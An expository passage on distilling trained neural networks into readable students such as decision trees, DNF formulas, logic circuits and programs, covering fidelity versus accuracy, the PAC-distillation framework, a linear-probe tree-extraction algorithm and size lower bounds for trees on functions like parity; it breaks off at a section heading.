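# Distilling Neural Networks into Shallow Logic Circuits and Small Programs

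## What it means to replace a network with a readable model

A neural network computes its answer by passing numbers through layers of weighted sums. Anyone with a copy can inspect the weights, but they can rarely tell from them why the network gave a particular answer, because each internal unit contributes to many answers and its effect depends on all the other units in its layer. One response is to build a second, simpler model that gives the same answers and that a person can read. Researchers call this distillation, though the word also covers the more common practice of compressing a large network into a small one that runs faster. The small network is usually as hard to read as the large one.

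The trained network is the teacher, and the simpler model that imitates it is the student. The person distilling the network first picks a target class, the set of models allowed as students, such as decision trees with at most 20 leaves, logic circuits with at most 50 gates, or Python functions of at most ten lines. That choice limits how closely any student can imitate the teacher. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls a student from a readable class a "surrogate". It contrasts using a surrogate with pruning, which simplifies a model within its own class, so a pruned network is still a network.

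The practice dates back at least to 1995, when Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN grows a decision tree by querying a trained network. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a tree in which each node uses the whole input to set the probability of taking each branch. On handwritten digits, the tree reached 94.45% test accuracy when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% when trained with help from a network that scored 99.21%.

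### Fidelity and accuracy

Those three percentages are accuracies, the share of inputs a model labels correctly. A student meant to explain its teacher needs high fidelity. Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which student and teacher give the same answer, right or wrong.

In this example, a teacher and two students predict whether each of 100 loan applications will end in repayment or default. The teacher is wrong on applications 1 to 10, and the first student is wrong on applications 11 to 20. Both are 90% accurate, but they disagree on 20 applications, so the student's fidelity is only 80%. The second student repeats the teacher's ten mistakes and makes five more, so its accuracy is 85% and its fidelity is 95%. A bank that wants good predictions should prefer the first student, and an auditor who wants to know how the teacher decides should prefer the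 second.

With two possible labels, a teacher of accuracy $a$ and a student of accuracy $b$ (both at least one half) can have any fidelity between $a+b-1$ and $1-|a-b|$. If both are 90% accurate, fidelity can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy and fidelity on the same trees. On heart-disease records, the tree was right in 81.8% of test cases and agreed with the network in 94.1%. In recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), the tree was right more often (87.6%) but agreed with its network less often (85.7%).

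A student model that is more accurate than its teacher must differ from it somewhere, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, trained students made of logic gates, and on some datasets the student was more accurate than the teacher. This helps a user who wants predictions, but it also proves to an auditor that the circuit differs from the network. Conversely, in the regression experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear students tracked a network's outputs closely but predicted the real target worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

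A gain in accuracy also doesn't show how faithfully the student reproduces the teacher, so fidelity has to be measured directly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the student's improvement when student and teacher shared an architecture, though fidelity always stayed below 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation on reasoning tasks.

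Measured fidelity should be compared with a baseline, because two models that are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of inputs even if neither was trained to copy the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore distil a second student, by the same procedure, from an independently trained teacher. If the second student agrees with the original teacher as often as the first does, the agreement comes from the models being good at the task.

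Whatever the target class, the training procedure may fail to find a perfect student even when one exists. In the same experiments, Stanton and colleagues gave the student exactly the teacher's architecture, so a perfect match certainly existed. Agreement passed 99% with a small network on handwritten digits, but it was far lower with a larger network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They name the difficulty of the optimisation as a key reason.

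### One function in four forms

The readable models mostly work on Boolean variables, which take the value 0 or 1. A threshold, such as "age over 40", turns a continuous measurement into a Boolean variable. A small example of such a model is the majority function of three variables $a$, $b$ and $c$, which equals 1 when at least two of them equal 1.

A **decision tree** begins with a test on one variable and branches on the result. Each branch leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the answer. The tree's depth is the largest number of tests on any path. To measure size, *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021) counts the leaves, while Craven and Shavlik count the internal nodes, which hold the tests.

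A **DNF formula** (for "disjunctive normal form") is an OR of terms. Each term is an AND of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Each term acts as a rule, and the formula outputs 1 when at least one rule is satisfied. The formula's size is its number of terms.

A **logic circuit** is a loop-free network of gates, in which each gate combines input variables or the outputs of other gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Circuits also differ in their fan-in, the number of inputs a gate may take, which can be two or unlimited, and in the types of gate they permit. AND, OR and NOT are standard, and some circuits add threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. A gate's output may feed several other gates, so a circuit can compute an intermediate result once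 and reuse it. *Average-case deterministic query complexity of boolean functions with fixed weight* (2024) calls a circuit a formula if each gate's output feeds at most one other gate.

A **program** is text written in a programming language, with arithmetic, named variables and loops. Unlike a circuit, which has a fixed number of input wires, a single program can handle inputs of any length.

| Form | Majority of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Size |
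|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Test $a$, then $b$. If they are equal, answer with their common value. If they differ, test $c$ and answer with its value. | 6 leaves, depth 3 |
| DNF formula | ($a$ AND $b$) OR ($a$ AND $c$) OR ($b$ AND $c$) | 3 terms |
| Circuit, AND and OR gates with fan-in 2 | $g_1$ = $a$ AND $b$; $g_2$ = $a$ OR $b$; $g_3$ = $g_2$ AND $c$; output = $g_1$ OR $g_3$ | 4 gates, depth 3 |
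| Circuit with a threshold gate | Output 1 when $a+b+c \geq 2$ | 1 gate, depth 1 |
| Program | `return int(a + b + c >= 2)` | 1 line |

Some of these forms can be converted into others with little increase in size. To turn a tree into a DNF formula, take every leaf with the answer 1 and write down the path to it as a term. The majority tree has three such leaves, which give ($a$ AND $b$) OR ($a$ AND NOT $b$ AND $c$) OR (NOT $a$ AND $b$ AND $c$). A tree with $s$ leaves therefore never needs more than $s$ terms. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) notes this bound and the more basic fact that every Boolean function has a DNF formula. A DNF formula is a circuit with one layer of AND gates and a single OR gate on top, if negations don't count toward size or depth and fan-in is unlimited. So a small shallow circuit can express anything a small tree can.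 Conversion in the other direction can increase the size enormously.

### The formal task

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, turned distillation into a precise problem named PAC-distillation. The model for it is PAC-learning, Leslie Valiant's theory from 1984, whose initials stand for "probably approximately correct". There is a source class $\mathcal{F}$ of possible teachers, a target class $\mathcal{G}$ of possible students, and a distribution $D$ over inputs. The algorithm receives a full description of a teacher $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$, together with $n$ random inputs from $D$, but it does not know $D$ itself. It must return a student $g$ from $\mathcal{G}$ such that

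$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[g(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \epsilon,$$

and it must succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the $n$ inputs, for every teacher in $\mathcal{F}$ and every distribution $D$.

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the permitted rate of disagreement, and $\delta$ allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. The definition does not use correct labels. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) note in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* that the rate of disagreement is one minus the fidelity, so $\epsilon = 0.01$ requires a fidelity of at least 99%.

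If a given student's fidelity is below 99%, the chance that it agrees with the teacher on 300 random inputs in a row is at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. If an algorithm picks its student from a million candidates, about 1,700 inputs are enough to keep the chance that any candidate with fidelity below 99% passes this test to 5%. Boix-Adserà proves a stronger result for countable classes of teachers and students. If students of arbitrarily high fidelity are attainable for every teacher, a number of samples proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ suffices, however large the two classes are. The teacher labels these samples, so they need no human labels. However, the theorem doesn't provide a fast algorithm for finding $g$, which is usually the hard part of distillation.

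Often the target class contains no good student at all. Suppose the best tree of depth 3 agrees with the teacher on 88% of inputs. No algorithm can then meet the definition with $\epsilon = 0.05$. The agnostic version asks only that the student come within $\epsilon$ of the best one available:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[g(x) \neq f(x)] - \min_{g' \in \mathcal{G}} \Pr_{x \sim D}[g'(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \epsilon,$$

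again with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the example, a fidelity of 83% would do. An agnostic guarantee is thus a statement about the search, and a student that carries one may still be a poor description of its teacher. It can also cost far more data, and for some pairs of classes no finite number of samples is enough.

Both versions measure disagreement only under $D$. With 20 Boolean inputs there are 1,048,576 possible cases, so a student with 99% fidelity under the uniform distribution can disagree with the teacher on more than 10,000 of them. If the teacher behaves oddly on a few rare inputs, a student can omit that behaviour and still pass. Boix-Adserà lists as an open problem the case where the inputs in use differ from those in the sample.

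### Samples, queries and weights

In PAC-learning, the algorithm receives only random inputs labeled with the teacher's answers. With query access, it can also run the teacher on inputs it chooses. PAC-distillation provides weight access, so the algorithm can also inspect the network's parameters and internal activations. Because an algorithm with the weights can also run the network, distillation is never harder than learning from samples, and it can be much easier.

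Suppose a teacher has $d$ Boolean inputs but its answer depends on only $k$ of them. Computer scientists conjecture that finding those $k$ from noisy random examples takes on the order of $d^k$ steps, which is $10^{15}$ for $d = 1000$ and $k = 5$. Querying the teacher on chosen inputs avoids this problem. Given two inputs on which the teacher's answers differ, the learner can make a third by taking the first input and switching half of the positions where the two differ to the second input's values. The teacher's answer on the third input must differ from its answer on one of the original two, and that pair differs in only about half as many positions. Repeating this roughly ten times isolates a single relevant variable among a thousand. Boix-Adserà cites a similar algorithm whose number of network evaluations grows as $k \log d + 2^k \log(1/\delta)$.

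TREPAN used queries to deal with a more common problem, which is that an ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs out of data as it descends. The promoter dataset had 468 examples, so fewer than thirty on average would reach a node four levels down. TREPAN generated extra inputs that satisfied all the tests on the path to the node, had the network label them, and considered at least 1,000 cases before each split. But it drew each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so some queries may have combined values that never occur together in reality.

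Distilling a network into a decision tree remains NP-hard in general when the algorithm can only query the network, so most computer scientists expect that no fast algorithm exists. Boix-Adserà avoids this obstacle by using access to the network's weights. The method reads the tree's intermediate steps from the network's activations, assuming that these steps are linear functions of the activations.

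### Beyond trees

That method helps only if a small tree can express what the teacher computes, and Boix-Adserà states explicitly that networks can and do learn functions with no small tree. Le and Weber (2026) give an example in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*. The input is a graph on $n$ vertices, and the task is to decide whether a path of at most two edges joins vertex 1 to vertex $n$. No decision tree of polynomial size can do this, but a DNF formula needs only $n-1$ terms, one for the direct edge and one for each possible intermediate vertex, and a program needs only a short loop.

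One open question listed at the end of Boix-Adserà's paper is whether the ideas behind the tree algorithm could extend to shallow logical circuits, which are more expressive than trees and may approximate the trained network better. The same question covers more expressive classes that people can still read, such as small Python programs. The paper offers no algorithm for either.

Le and Weber have since extended the framework to students that are graph neural networks. These networks apply one local rule at every vertex for a fixed number of rounds, and the rule is a small decision tree. Le and Weber prove that distillation into this class is possible if the teacher's activations linearly encode simple versions of the same loop. The running time is exponential in the number of vertices, so they present the theorem as a complexity result and do not claim that the method scales to large graphs.

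## Extracting a decision tree from a network's internal features

Boix-Adserà's tree algorithm is the baseline that any method for extracting circuits or programs from a network's weights would have to extend. It assumes that some small decision tree gives the same answer as the network on every input. The algorithm tests which of the tree's possible intermediate steps appear in the network's activations, then assembles a tree from those steps.

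### The linear representation property

Run the network on an input $x$ and write the outputs of all $m$ internal neurons as one vector, $\varphi(x)$. The network represents a feature $g$ linearly if one fixed weighted sum of those outputs equals $g(x)$ on every input. Boix-Adserà also limits the size of the weights. For a collection $\mathcal{G}$ of features and a number $\tau > 0$, the linear representation property requires every $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$ to have a weight vector $w_g$ with

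$$w_g \cdot \varphi(x) = g(x) \ \text{ for all } x, \qquad \|w_g\| \leq \tau,$$

where $\|w_g\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Without the limit, a wide network could have the property by accident, because huge weights can amplify tiny differences between neurons into almost any function. In cases that theorists have worked out, a network trained with a gradient-based method on a function of $k$ of its $d$ inputs can represent every other function of those $k$ inputs with weights whose size does not grow with $d$. Before training, some of these functions need weights of norm $d^{\Omega(k)}$, or $d$ raised to a power at least proportional to $k$.

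For a decision tree, $\mathcal{G}$ contains one feature per node, the AND of the literals on the path from the root to that node. This "path AND" equals 1 on exactly the inputs that reach the node. The root's path is empty, so its feature is the constant 1.

Evidence for linear features comes from several kinds of network. In early word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Later researchers used linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fit to predict a chosen feature. Boix-Adserà's review lists probes that recovered the sentiment of a text, the truth or falsehood of a statement, and the state of an Othello board in a network trained only on sequences of moves. Other researchers erased a concept from a network by removing the direction that encodes it.

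These results make the property plausible, but the tree algorithm needs every intermediate step of the computation. If one path AND is missing, the search can lose everything below it. The definition also requires equality on all inputs, including those that never occur in practice. Boix-Adserà considers an approximate version, with a small mean squared error, more natural and states that the guarantees could extend to it.

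### The two phases

Phase 1 searches for path ANDs, starting from the empty AND. It fits a linear probe to each candidate on uniformly random inputs, with the probe's weights limited to norm at most $\tau$. If the probe's mean squared error is small enough, the algorithm keeps the candidate and extends it by one literal in every possible way to form candidates for the next level. The search can't miss a true path AND, except through sampling error, because every shorter part of the path starting from the root is also a path AND and passes its own probe.

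An AND of $i$ literals equals 1 on a fraction $2^{-i}$ of uniformly random inputs, so a useless probe that always outputs 0 has an error of $2^{-i}$. The tolerance for such an AND is one eighth of that, or $2^{-i-3}$. Candidates on the last level go to Phase 2 without a probe.

Phase 2 uses samples from the actual input distribution $D$. For each candidate AND, $S$, it estimates

$$v_S = \Pr[x \text{ satisfies } S \text{ and } f(x)=1] - \Pr[x \text{ satisfies } S \text{ and } f(x)=0],$$

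where $f$ is the teacher. A leaf at $S$ that answers 1 adds $v_S$ to the tree's score, and a leaf that answers 0 adds $-v_S$. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the total score is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, or twice the fidelity minus one.

The best single leaf at $S$ therefore scores $|v_S|$. The tree can also test another variable $x_j$ at $S$, followed by the best available subtrees at $S$ AND $x_j$ and at $S$ AND NOT $x_j$. Dynamic programming computes and stores the best subtree for each candidate AND and each permitted size, then reuses these results higher up the tree. This finds the highest-scoring tree without enumerating whole trees.

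### A depth-2 tree by hand

Suppose a teacher network has four Boolean inputs and outputs $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1 = 0$, so $x_4$ is irrelevant. The smallest decision tree for this function has seven nodes. Suppose also that the network has exactly seven activations, one for each node, and that each activation is the AND of the conditions on the path from the root to its node.

Phase 1 first probes the eight single literals. The probes for $x_1$ and NOT $x_1$ have no error. For $x_2$, the activations determine the value when $x_1 = 1$ but carry no information about it when $x_1 = 0$. In that case the best guess is 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4, so the average error is 1/8. The same holds for $x_3$. The error for $x_4$ is 1/4. The tolerance is 1/16, and the probe routine reliably rejects literals with an error of at least twice that, so only $x_1$ and NOT $x_1$ remain. Each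 has six extensions.

The scores that matter in Phase 2, for uniformly random inputs, are these:

| Candidate AND | Share of inputs that satisfy it | $v_S$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 1/4 | +1/4 |
| $x_1$ AND NOT $x_2$ | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| NOT $x_1$ AND $x_3$ | 1/4 | +1/4 |
| NOT $x_1$ AND NOT $x_3$ | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| NOT $x_2$ | 1/2 | −1/4 |

On the branch where $x_1$ is true, a test on $x_2$ scores 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. On the branch where $x_1$ is false, a test on $x_3$ also scores 1/2. The tree with $x_1$ at the root and these two tests below it therefore scores 1, which is perfect fidelity. With $x_2$ at the root, no depth-2 tree scores more than 1/2, or 75% fidelity.

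In this example, using the activations also leads to a smaller tree. The probe finds $x_1$ because the network computes with it, and the tree that starts with $x_1$ has four leaves and depth 2. An algorithm that greedily picks the most informative single test would start with $x_2$ or $x_3$ instead, because $x_1$ on its own has no correlation with the teacher's answer. The exact tree from that start has six leaves and depth 3.

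### Why the search stays small

Phase 1 would be hopeless if most candidates passed. With 100 inputs there are about 2.4 billion ANDs of five literals. Boix-Adserà's main lemma says that if a network can represent a set of $k$-literal ANDs with weights of norm at most $\tau$, the set has at most

$$2^{3k+4}\,\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\varphi(x)\|^2$$

members, where the average is over uniformly random inputs. The number of inputs, $d$, doesn't appear in the bound. Each survivor has at most $2d$ extensions, so the number of candidates on a level grows in proportion to $d$ and not to $d^k$.

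Boix-Adserà's proof compares determinants, but a shorter argument shows why such a bound holds. Code each input as +1 or −1. An AND of $k$ literals is then a product of $k$ factors of the form $(1 \pm x_i)/2$. Expanding it gives a term with the product of all $k$ variables and a coefficient of $\pm 2^{-k}$. A probe with weights of norm $\tau$ can reproduce this term only if the activations correlate with the product by at least $2^{-k}/\tau$. Products of different sets of variables are uncorrelated, so the squares of these correlations add up to at most $\mathbb{E}\|\varphi(x)\|^2$. At most $4^k \tau^2\, \mathbb{E}\|\varphi(x)\|^2$ sets of variables can therefore meet this condition. Each set gives $2^k$ ANDs, one for each choice of negations, and the remaining factor of 16 in the lemma allows for probe error.

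The published lemma sets too loose a limit on that error. Its statement allows a mean squared error of $2^{-k-2}$, but its proof uses $2^{-2k-4}$, and the looser limit fails in a simple example. Suppose the activations are 1,000 inputs, coded as ±1, and a constant. Leaving out the product term of a two-literal AND gives a weighted sum of activations with a squared error of 1/16, exactly the stated limit for $k=2$. All 1,998,000 two-literal ANDs therefore qualify, although the lemma's formula allows only about 192,000. Using the stricter tolerance in the probes fixes this. True path ANDs still pass, because their error is zero, and the extra computation is polynomial in $2^R$, where $R$ is the depth of the search, which fits within the running times that Boix-Adserà claims.

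### Running time

Let the true tree have size $s$ and depth $r$, and let the activations have norm at most $B$. Of the algorithms Boix-Adserà cites that only query the teacher, the fastest is by Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) and requires uniformly distributed inputs.

| Method | Input distribution | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples only | Arbitrary | $d^{O(\log s)}$, and the tree may be much larger than $s$ |
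| Queries (Blanc and colleagues) | Uniform | about $d^2 \cdot (s/\epsilon)^{O(\log((\log s)/\epsilon))}$ |
| Activations (Boix-Adserà) | Uniform | polynomial in $d, m, s, 1/\epsilon, \log(1/\delta), \tau, B$ |
| Activations (Boix-Adserà) | Arbitrary | polynomial in the same quantities and in $2^r$ |

The factor $2^r$ disappears for uniform inputs because few of them reach deep branches. A leaf at depth $\log_2(s/\epsilon)$ receives a fraction $\epsilon/s$ of the inputs, so cutting off everything below that depth changes the answer on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of them. Under an arbitrary distribution, one deep leaf might receive most of the inputs, so the search has to cover the tree's full depth. The algorithm then runs in polynomial time only for trees of depth $O(\log s)$.

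For uniform inputs and a fixed $\epsilon$, the improvement over the query algorithm is modest, since the query algorithm's exponent grows only like $\log \log s$. The improvement is larger for arbitrary distributions, where the problem is NP-hard with query access alone. The extraction algorithm requires the linear representation property, while the query algorithm works on any teacher that computes a small tree.

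### The experiment

To test whether trained networks have the property, Boix-Adserà generated five random decision trees at each depth from 2 to 5, on 100 Boolean inputs. A 5-layer ResNet (a network in which each layer adds its result to its input) learned each tree from 100,000 random examples for depths 2 to 4 and a million for depth 5. At each level, the implementation kept the $k$ candidates whose probes had the lowest error on 10,000 held-out samples, instead of testing the error against a fixed tolerance.

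| Depth | Kept per level ($k$) | Average number of probes | Share of possible probes | Agreement with the true tree, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2,141 | 10.7% | 100% in all five |
| 3 | 50 | 18,341 | 1.4% | 100% in all five |
| 4 | 200 | 93,519 | 0.15% | 100% in all five |
| 5 | 10 | 7,930 | 0.0003% | 69% to 81% |
| 5 | 200 | 131,617 | 0.005% | 100% in three, 94% and 96% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 539,362 | 0.02% | 100% in four, 97% |

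At depth 5, about 539,000 of the roughly 2.5 billion possible probes were enough to recover four of the five trees exactly. This is good evidence that these networks represented the path ANDs linearly. It is weaker evidence about $\tau$, because the ranking replaced the explicit limit on the weights.

The ranking also did not separate the tree's path ANDs well from other ANDs. A depth-5 tree has at most 32 path ANDs per level, but even with 500 candidates kept per level, two of the five trees still came out at 97%. One likely reason is that a network that has learned a function of certain variables can represent many other functions of them, so ANDs that are not in the tree also get low errors.

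The experiment used only synthetic tasks with uniformly random inputs, and the right answer was always a tree. It shows that the algorithm can recover a tree when one is there. It does not test how often networks trained on real data compute something close to a small tree, and Boix-Adserà leaves such tests to future work.

### What breaks when the target is a circuit

Boix-Adserà hopes the two phases will serve as a blueprint for other target classes. An algorithm would first extract features from the network and then build the student around them. The obstacles described below come from analysis rather than published results.

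The search changes first. A path AND always extends a shorter one by a single literal, but a gate can combine any two earlier gates. Ten of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs depend on both inputs, so 100 inputs, which form 4,950 pairs, give 49,500 candidates for the first layer. That is feasible, since the depth-5 tree experiment used ten times as many probes. But if 1,000 of those gates are kept, the second layer can combine any two of 1,100 signals, which gives about six million candidates, compared with at most 200,000 for a tree search that keeps 1,000 paths.

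The lemma doesn't prevent this growth. It covers ANDs of literals, and a similar argument handles the other first-layer gates, but functions in later layers can overlap heavily. Suppose the activations include one 0/1 indicator for each of the 32 leaves of a depth-5 tree. Exactly one indicator equals 1 on any input, so this part of the activation vector has norm 1. The OR of any group of leaves is the sum of their indicators, so a linear probe recovers it exactly with small weights. Three layers of OR gates can join up to eight leaves, giving about 15 million different functions, and all of them pass the probe test. A circuit search would therefore need a further filter, such as a test of whether the network's answer changes when the feature is altered.

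Phase 2 fails for a different reason. The dynamic program can optimise each subtree separately because a tree's score is a sum over its leaves. A circuit's score doesn't split into independent parts this way, because one gate may feed several others, and the effect of changing it depends on the rest of the circuit.

The assumption also becomes less definite, because a function usually has several small circuits with different intermediate steps. The four-gate circuit for the majority of $a$, $b$ and $c$ computes $a$ OR $b$ as an intermediate step, while the three-term DNF formula computes $a$ AND $c$. A network might represent one of these linearly but not the other. A theorem about circuits would have to specify which circuit's gates the network represents.

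### Extensions beyond trees

Le and Weber apply the two phases to their graph neural networks. Each vertex holds one bit, and a decision tree of depth $r$ updates it by reading the neighbours' bits and the graph's edges. After $l$ rounds of this loop, the bit at vertex $n$ is the answer. Phase 1 again grows ANDs one literal at a time, but the probe's target is now the answer the whole loop gives when that AND replaces the tree. If the AND has $k$ literals, the loop's answer still depends on at most $k$ input bits, and Le and Weber use this bound to adapt the counting lemma.

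The proof seems to skip a case. An AND can include literals that select which vertex it applies to. If they select a vertex other than $n$, the loop returns 0 for every graph. A probe with no weights can predict this constant, so all of these candidates pass, and the counting argument does not limit the number of such candidates.

Phase 2 has to fit the trees of all $n$ vertices together, with one statistic for each combination of $n$ paths, so its running time is polynomial in $s^n$ and $2^{nrl}$. Unrolling the loop into one ordinary tree and applying Boix-Adserà's algorithm would take time $2^{O(r^l)}$. With six vertices, six rounds and trees of depth 5, the exponents are on the order of 180 and 15,625 respectively. The first method is much faster, but both are impractical at that size. The theorem gives an efficient algorithm only when $n$ and $l$ are constant and the trees are shallow.

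Le and Weber's experiments, with those six vertices and six rounds, therefore use a heuristic version. The extracted students agreed with their teachers on about 75% of inputs at depth 2, 90% at depth 3, 65% to 70% at depth 4 and 74% at depth 5. In one depth-2 setting, the search probed all 1,734 candidates and agreement was still only about 75%, so the loss must have occurred after the search. A student that always gives the same answer can also score well if the teacher strongly favours one label, so the 90% is hard to interpret.

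The probe results give little support for the assumption. Without a limit on the weights, the probes' average squared test error ranged from 0.06 to 0.33, while always guessing 1/2 for a 0/1 feature gives 0.25. With the norm of the weights limited to 0.001, the errors rose to between 0.22 and 1.9. A probe with all its weights set to zero would have done better than the worst of these, so poor optimisation probably accounts for some of the error.

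*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) also extends distillation, but to look for structure inside language models rather than to produce readable logic. It distills one block of neurons from the middle of each of three models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The student is a mixture of experts, a collection of small blocks with a router that activates only a few of them for each input. On activations from real text, the student matched the original block better than an ordinary small block with the same number of active neurons. This advantage largely disappeared on random Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real activations.

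That control experiment also matters for circuits. PAC-distillation requires success under every input distribution, whereas the student here worked because real activations have special structure. Boix-Adsera proposes that each activation vector is approximately a combination of a few vectors from a large dictionary. If so, a theorem in the same paper shows that sparse mixtures can approximate any linear function. But the experts are still small numerical networks, so a person can't read the student as a set of rules.

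Other methods produce logic without searching for features. *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* (2026) translates a class of networks into equivalent logical formulas, neuron by neuron. The translation does not require a linear representation property, but the formulas' size is polynomial in the size of the network, so a large network can still produce large formulas. Suh and Jha train their logic-gate students to match the teacher's output probabilities, without probing its activations. None of these methods builds a small circuit from gates found inside the network, which is what Boix-Adserà's open question requires.

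## What circuits and programs can say briefly and trees cannot

Searching for a circuit is harder than searching for a tree, so it is worthwhile only if the teacher computes a function that no small tree can match. Many simple functions have this property. Whether a particular teacher requires a richer class than trees also depends on how much fidelity the user needs and which inputs matter to them.

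### An OR of ten ANDs

Suppose warning signs come in ten pairs, and a bank's network refuses a loan if the applicant shows both signs in any pair. This teacher network has 20 Boolean inputs, $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{10}, y_{10}$, and outputs 1 if $x_i$ and $y_i$ both equal 1 for some $i$. A circuit of depth 5 computes this with 19 gates of fan-in two, ten AND gates and nine OR gates. The DNF formula has ten terms, one for each pair.

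A tree that matches the teacher exactly needs at least 1,024 leaves that output 0. The teacher outputs 0 on each of the $2^{10}$ inputs with exactly one 1 in each pair. Suppose two of these inputs, $u$ and $v$, reach the same leaf. They differ in some pair, where one has (1,0) and the other has (0,1). The path to the leaf cannot test either variable in that pair, because the test would separate $u$ from $v$. Changing that pair in $u$ to (1,1) therefore gives a new input that reaches the same leaf. The teacher outputs 1 on this input, so the leaf is wrong on either $u$ or the new input. Hence each of the 1,024 inputs needs its own leaf.

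A tree that reads the pairs in order, and skips $y_i$ when $x_i = 0$, has 1,024 leaves that output 0 and 1,023 that output 1. It is this large because its branches never merge. A pair can fail because $x_i = 0$ or because $y_i = 0$, and the tree needs a separate copy of the remaining computation for each case, even though the copies are identical. An eleventh pair would add two gates to the circuit and double the number of leaves that output 0.

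The DNF formula is small only because the label 1 stands for refusal. If 1 stood for approval, the teacher would compute the negated function, which is an AND of ORs, or CNF formula. By the argument above, applied to terms instead of leaves, a DNF formula for this function would need 1,024 terms, while the circuit would need one extra NOT gate. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) relies on the general fact that no translation from CNF to DNF keeps the size polynomial.

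All of this concerns exact agreement. On uniformly random inputs, each pair fails three times in four, so the teacher answers 0 on only $(3/4)^{10}$, or 5.6%, of them. A single-leaf tree that always answers 1 has 94.4% fidelity, though it explains nothing. To do better, a tree needs leaves that answer 0. Each of these raises fidelity by at most 1/1,024, because the path to even the best one has to include a 0 from nine or ten of the pairs. So 99% fidelity takes at least 48 such leaves, and pruning the pair-by-pair tree to 99% still keeps about 450.

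Small trees can do much worse on a different input distribution. For example, applicants who know the bank's rules might stay just inside them. Suppose half the inputs have exactly one 1 in each pair, and the other half are made from such inputs by changing one random pair to (1,1). The tree that always answers 1 now has a fidelity of 50%. A tree that reads only the first $k$ pairs, and answers 0 if it finds no (1,1), reaches $50 + 5k$ percent with $2^k$ leaves that answer 0, so it needs 256 such leaves to reach 90%. The 19-gate circuit is right on every input, so its fidelity is 100% under any distribution.

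The advantage of rules over trees can be much smaller on standard test datasets. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) compared rules from trained networks with trees trained on the same data. The networks gave fewer and shorter rules than ordinary decision trees. The paper also tested OSDTs, which are trees from an algorithm that searches for an optimal small tree. The rules were more compact than OSDTs on the Monk dataset but less compact on the Mushroom dataset. Some of the excess size of ordinary trees therefore probably comes from the algorithms that grow them.

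### Parity

Parity equals 1 when an odd number of inputs equal 1. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, computes the parity of two bits. Nineteen XOR gates can compute the parity of 20 bits at depth 5. Replacing each XOR gate with two ANDs and an OR gives 57 gates and depth 10, not counting negations.

For trees, parity is as bad as a function can be. A leaf whose path tests fewer than 20 variables leaves at least one variable untested. Flipping that variable changes the parity but not the leaf, so the leaf is right on exactly half of the inputs that reach it. A leaf whose path tests all 20 variables receives a single input, a fraction $2^{-20}$ of the total, and can be right on it. Compared with guessing, it gains half of that fraction. A tree with $s$ leaves therefore has a fidelity on uniform inputs of at most

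$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2^{21}}.$$

With 1,000 leaves this is 50.05%. Reaching 99% fidelity takes more than a million leaves, and an exact tree has 1,048,576, so allowing 1% error barely shrinks the tree.

Testing a tree only on the inputs used to build it could hide this failure. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) proves that for any $m$ samples of a Boolean function, some tree with at most $2m-1$ nodes fits them all. A tree with 1,000 leaves can therefore agree with a parity teacher on all 1,000 inputs used to build it, but on only about half of new ones.

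DNF formulas do better than trees if the user accepts many errors. An exact formula for the parity of $n$ bits has $2^{n-1}$ terms, or 524,288 for 20 bits, and no Boolean function needs more. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, proved that $2^{(1-2\epsilon)n}$ terms are enough for parity if the formula may be wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of uniform inputs. For 20 bits and $\epsilon = 1/4$, that is 1,024 terms. A formula of this size splits the bits into two groups of ten, uses 512 terms for each, and outputs 1 if either group has odd parity. It is wrong only when both groups are odd, which is a quarter of inputs. A tree needs 524,288 leaves to reach the same 75% accuracy.

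The formula becomes unreadable at higher fidelity. Blais and Tan also proved that its longest term must have at least $(1-2\epsilon)n$ literals, so at 99% fidelity ($\epsilon = 0.01$) on 20 bits, at least one term must include every input.

### Why depth and gate type matter

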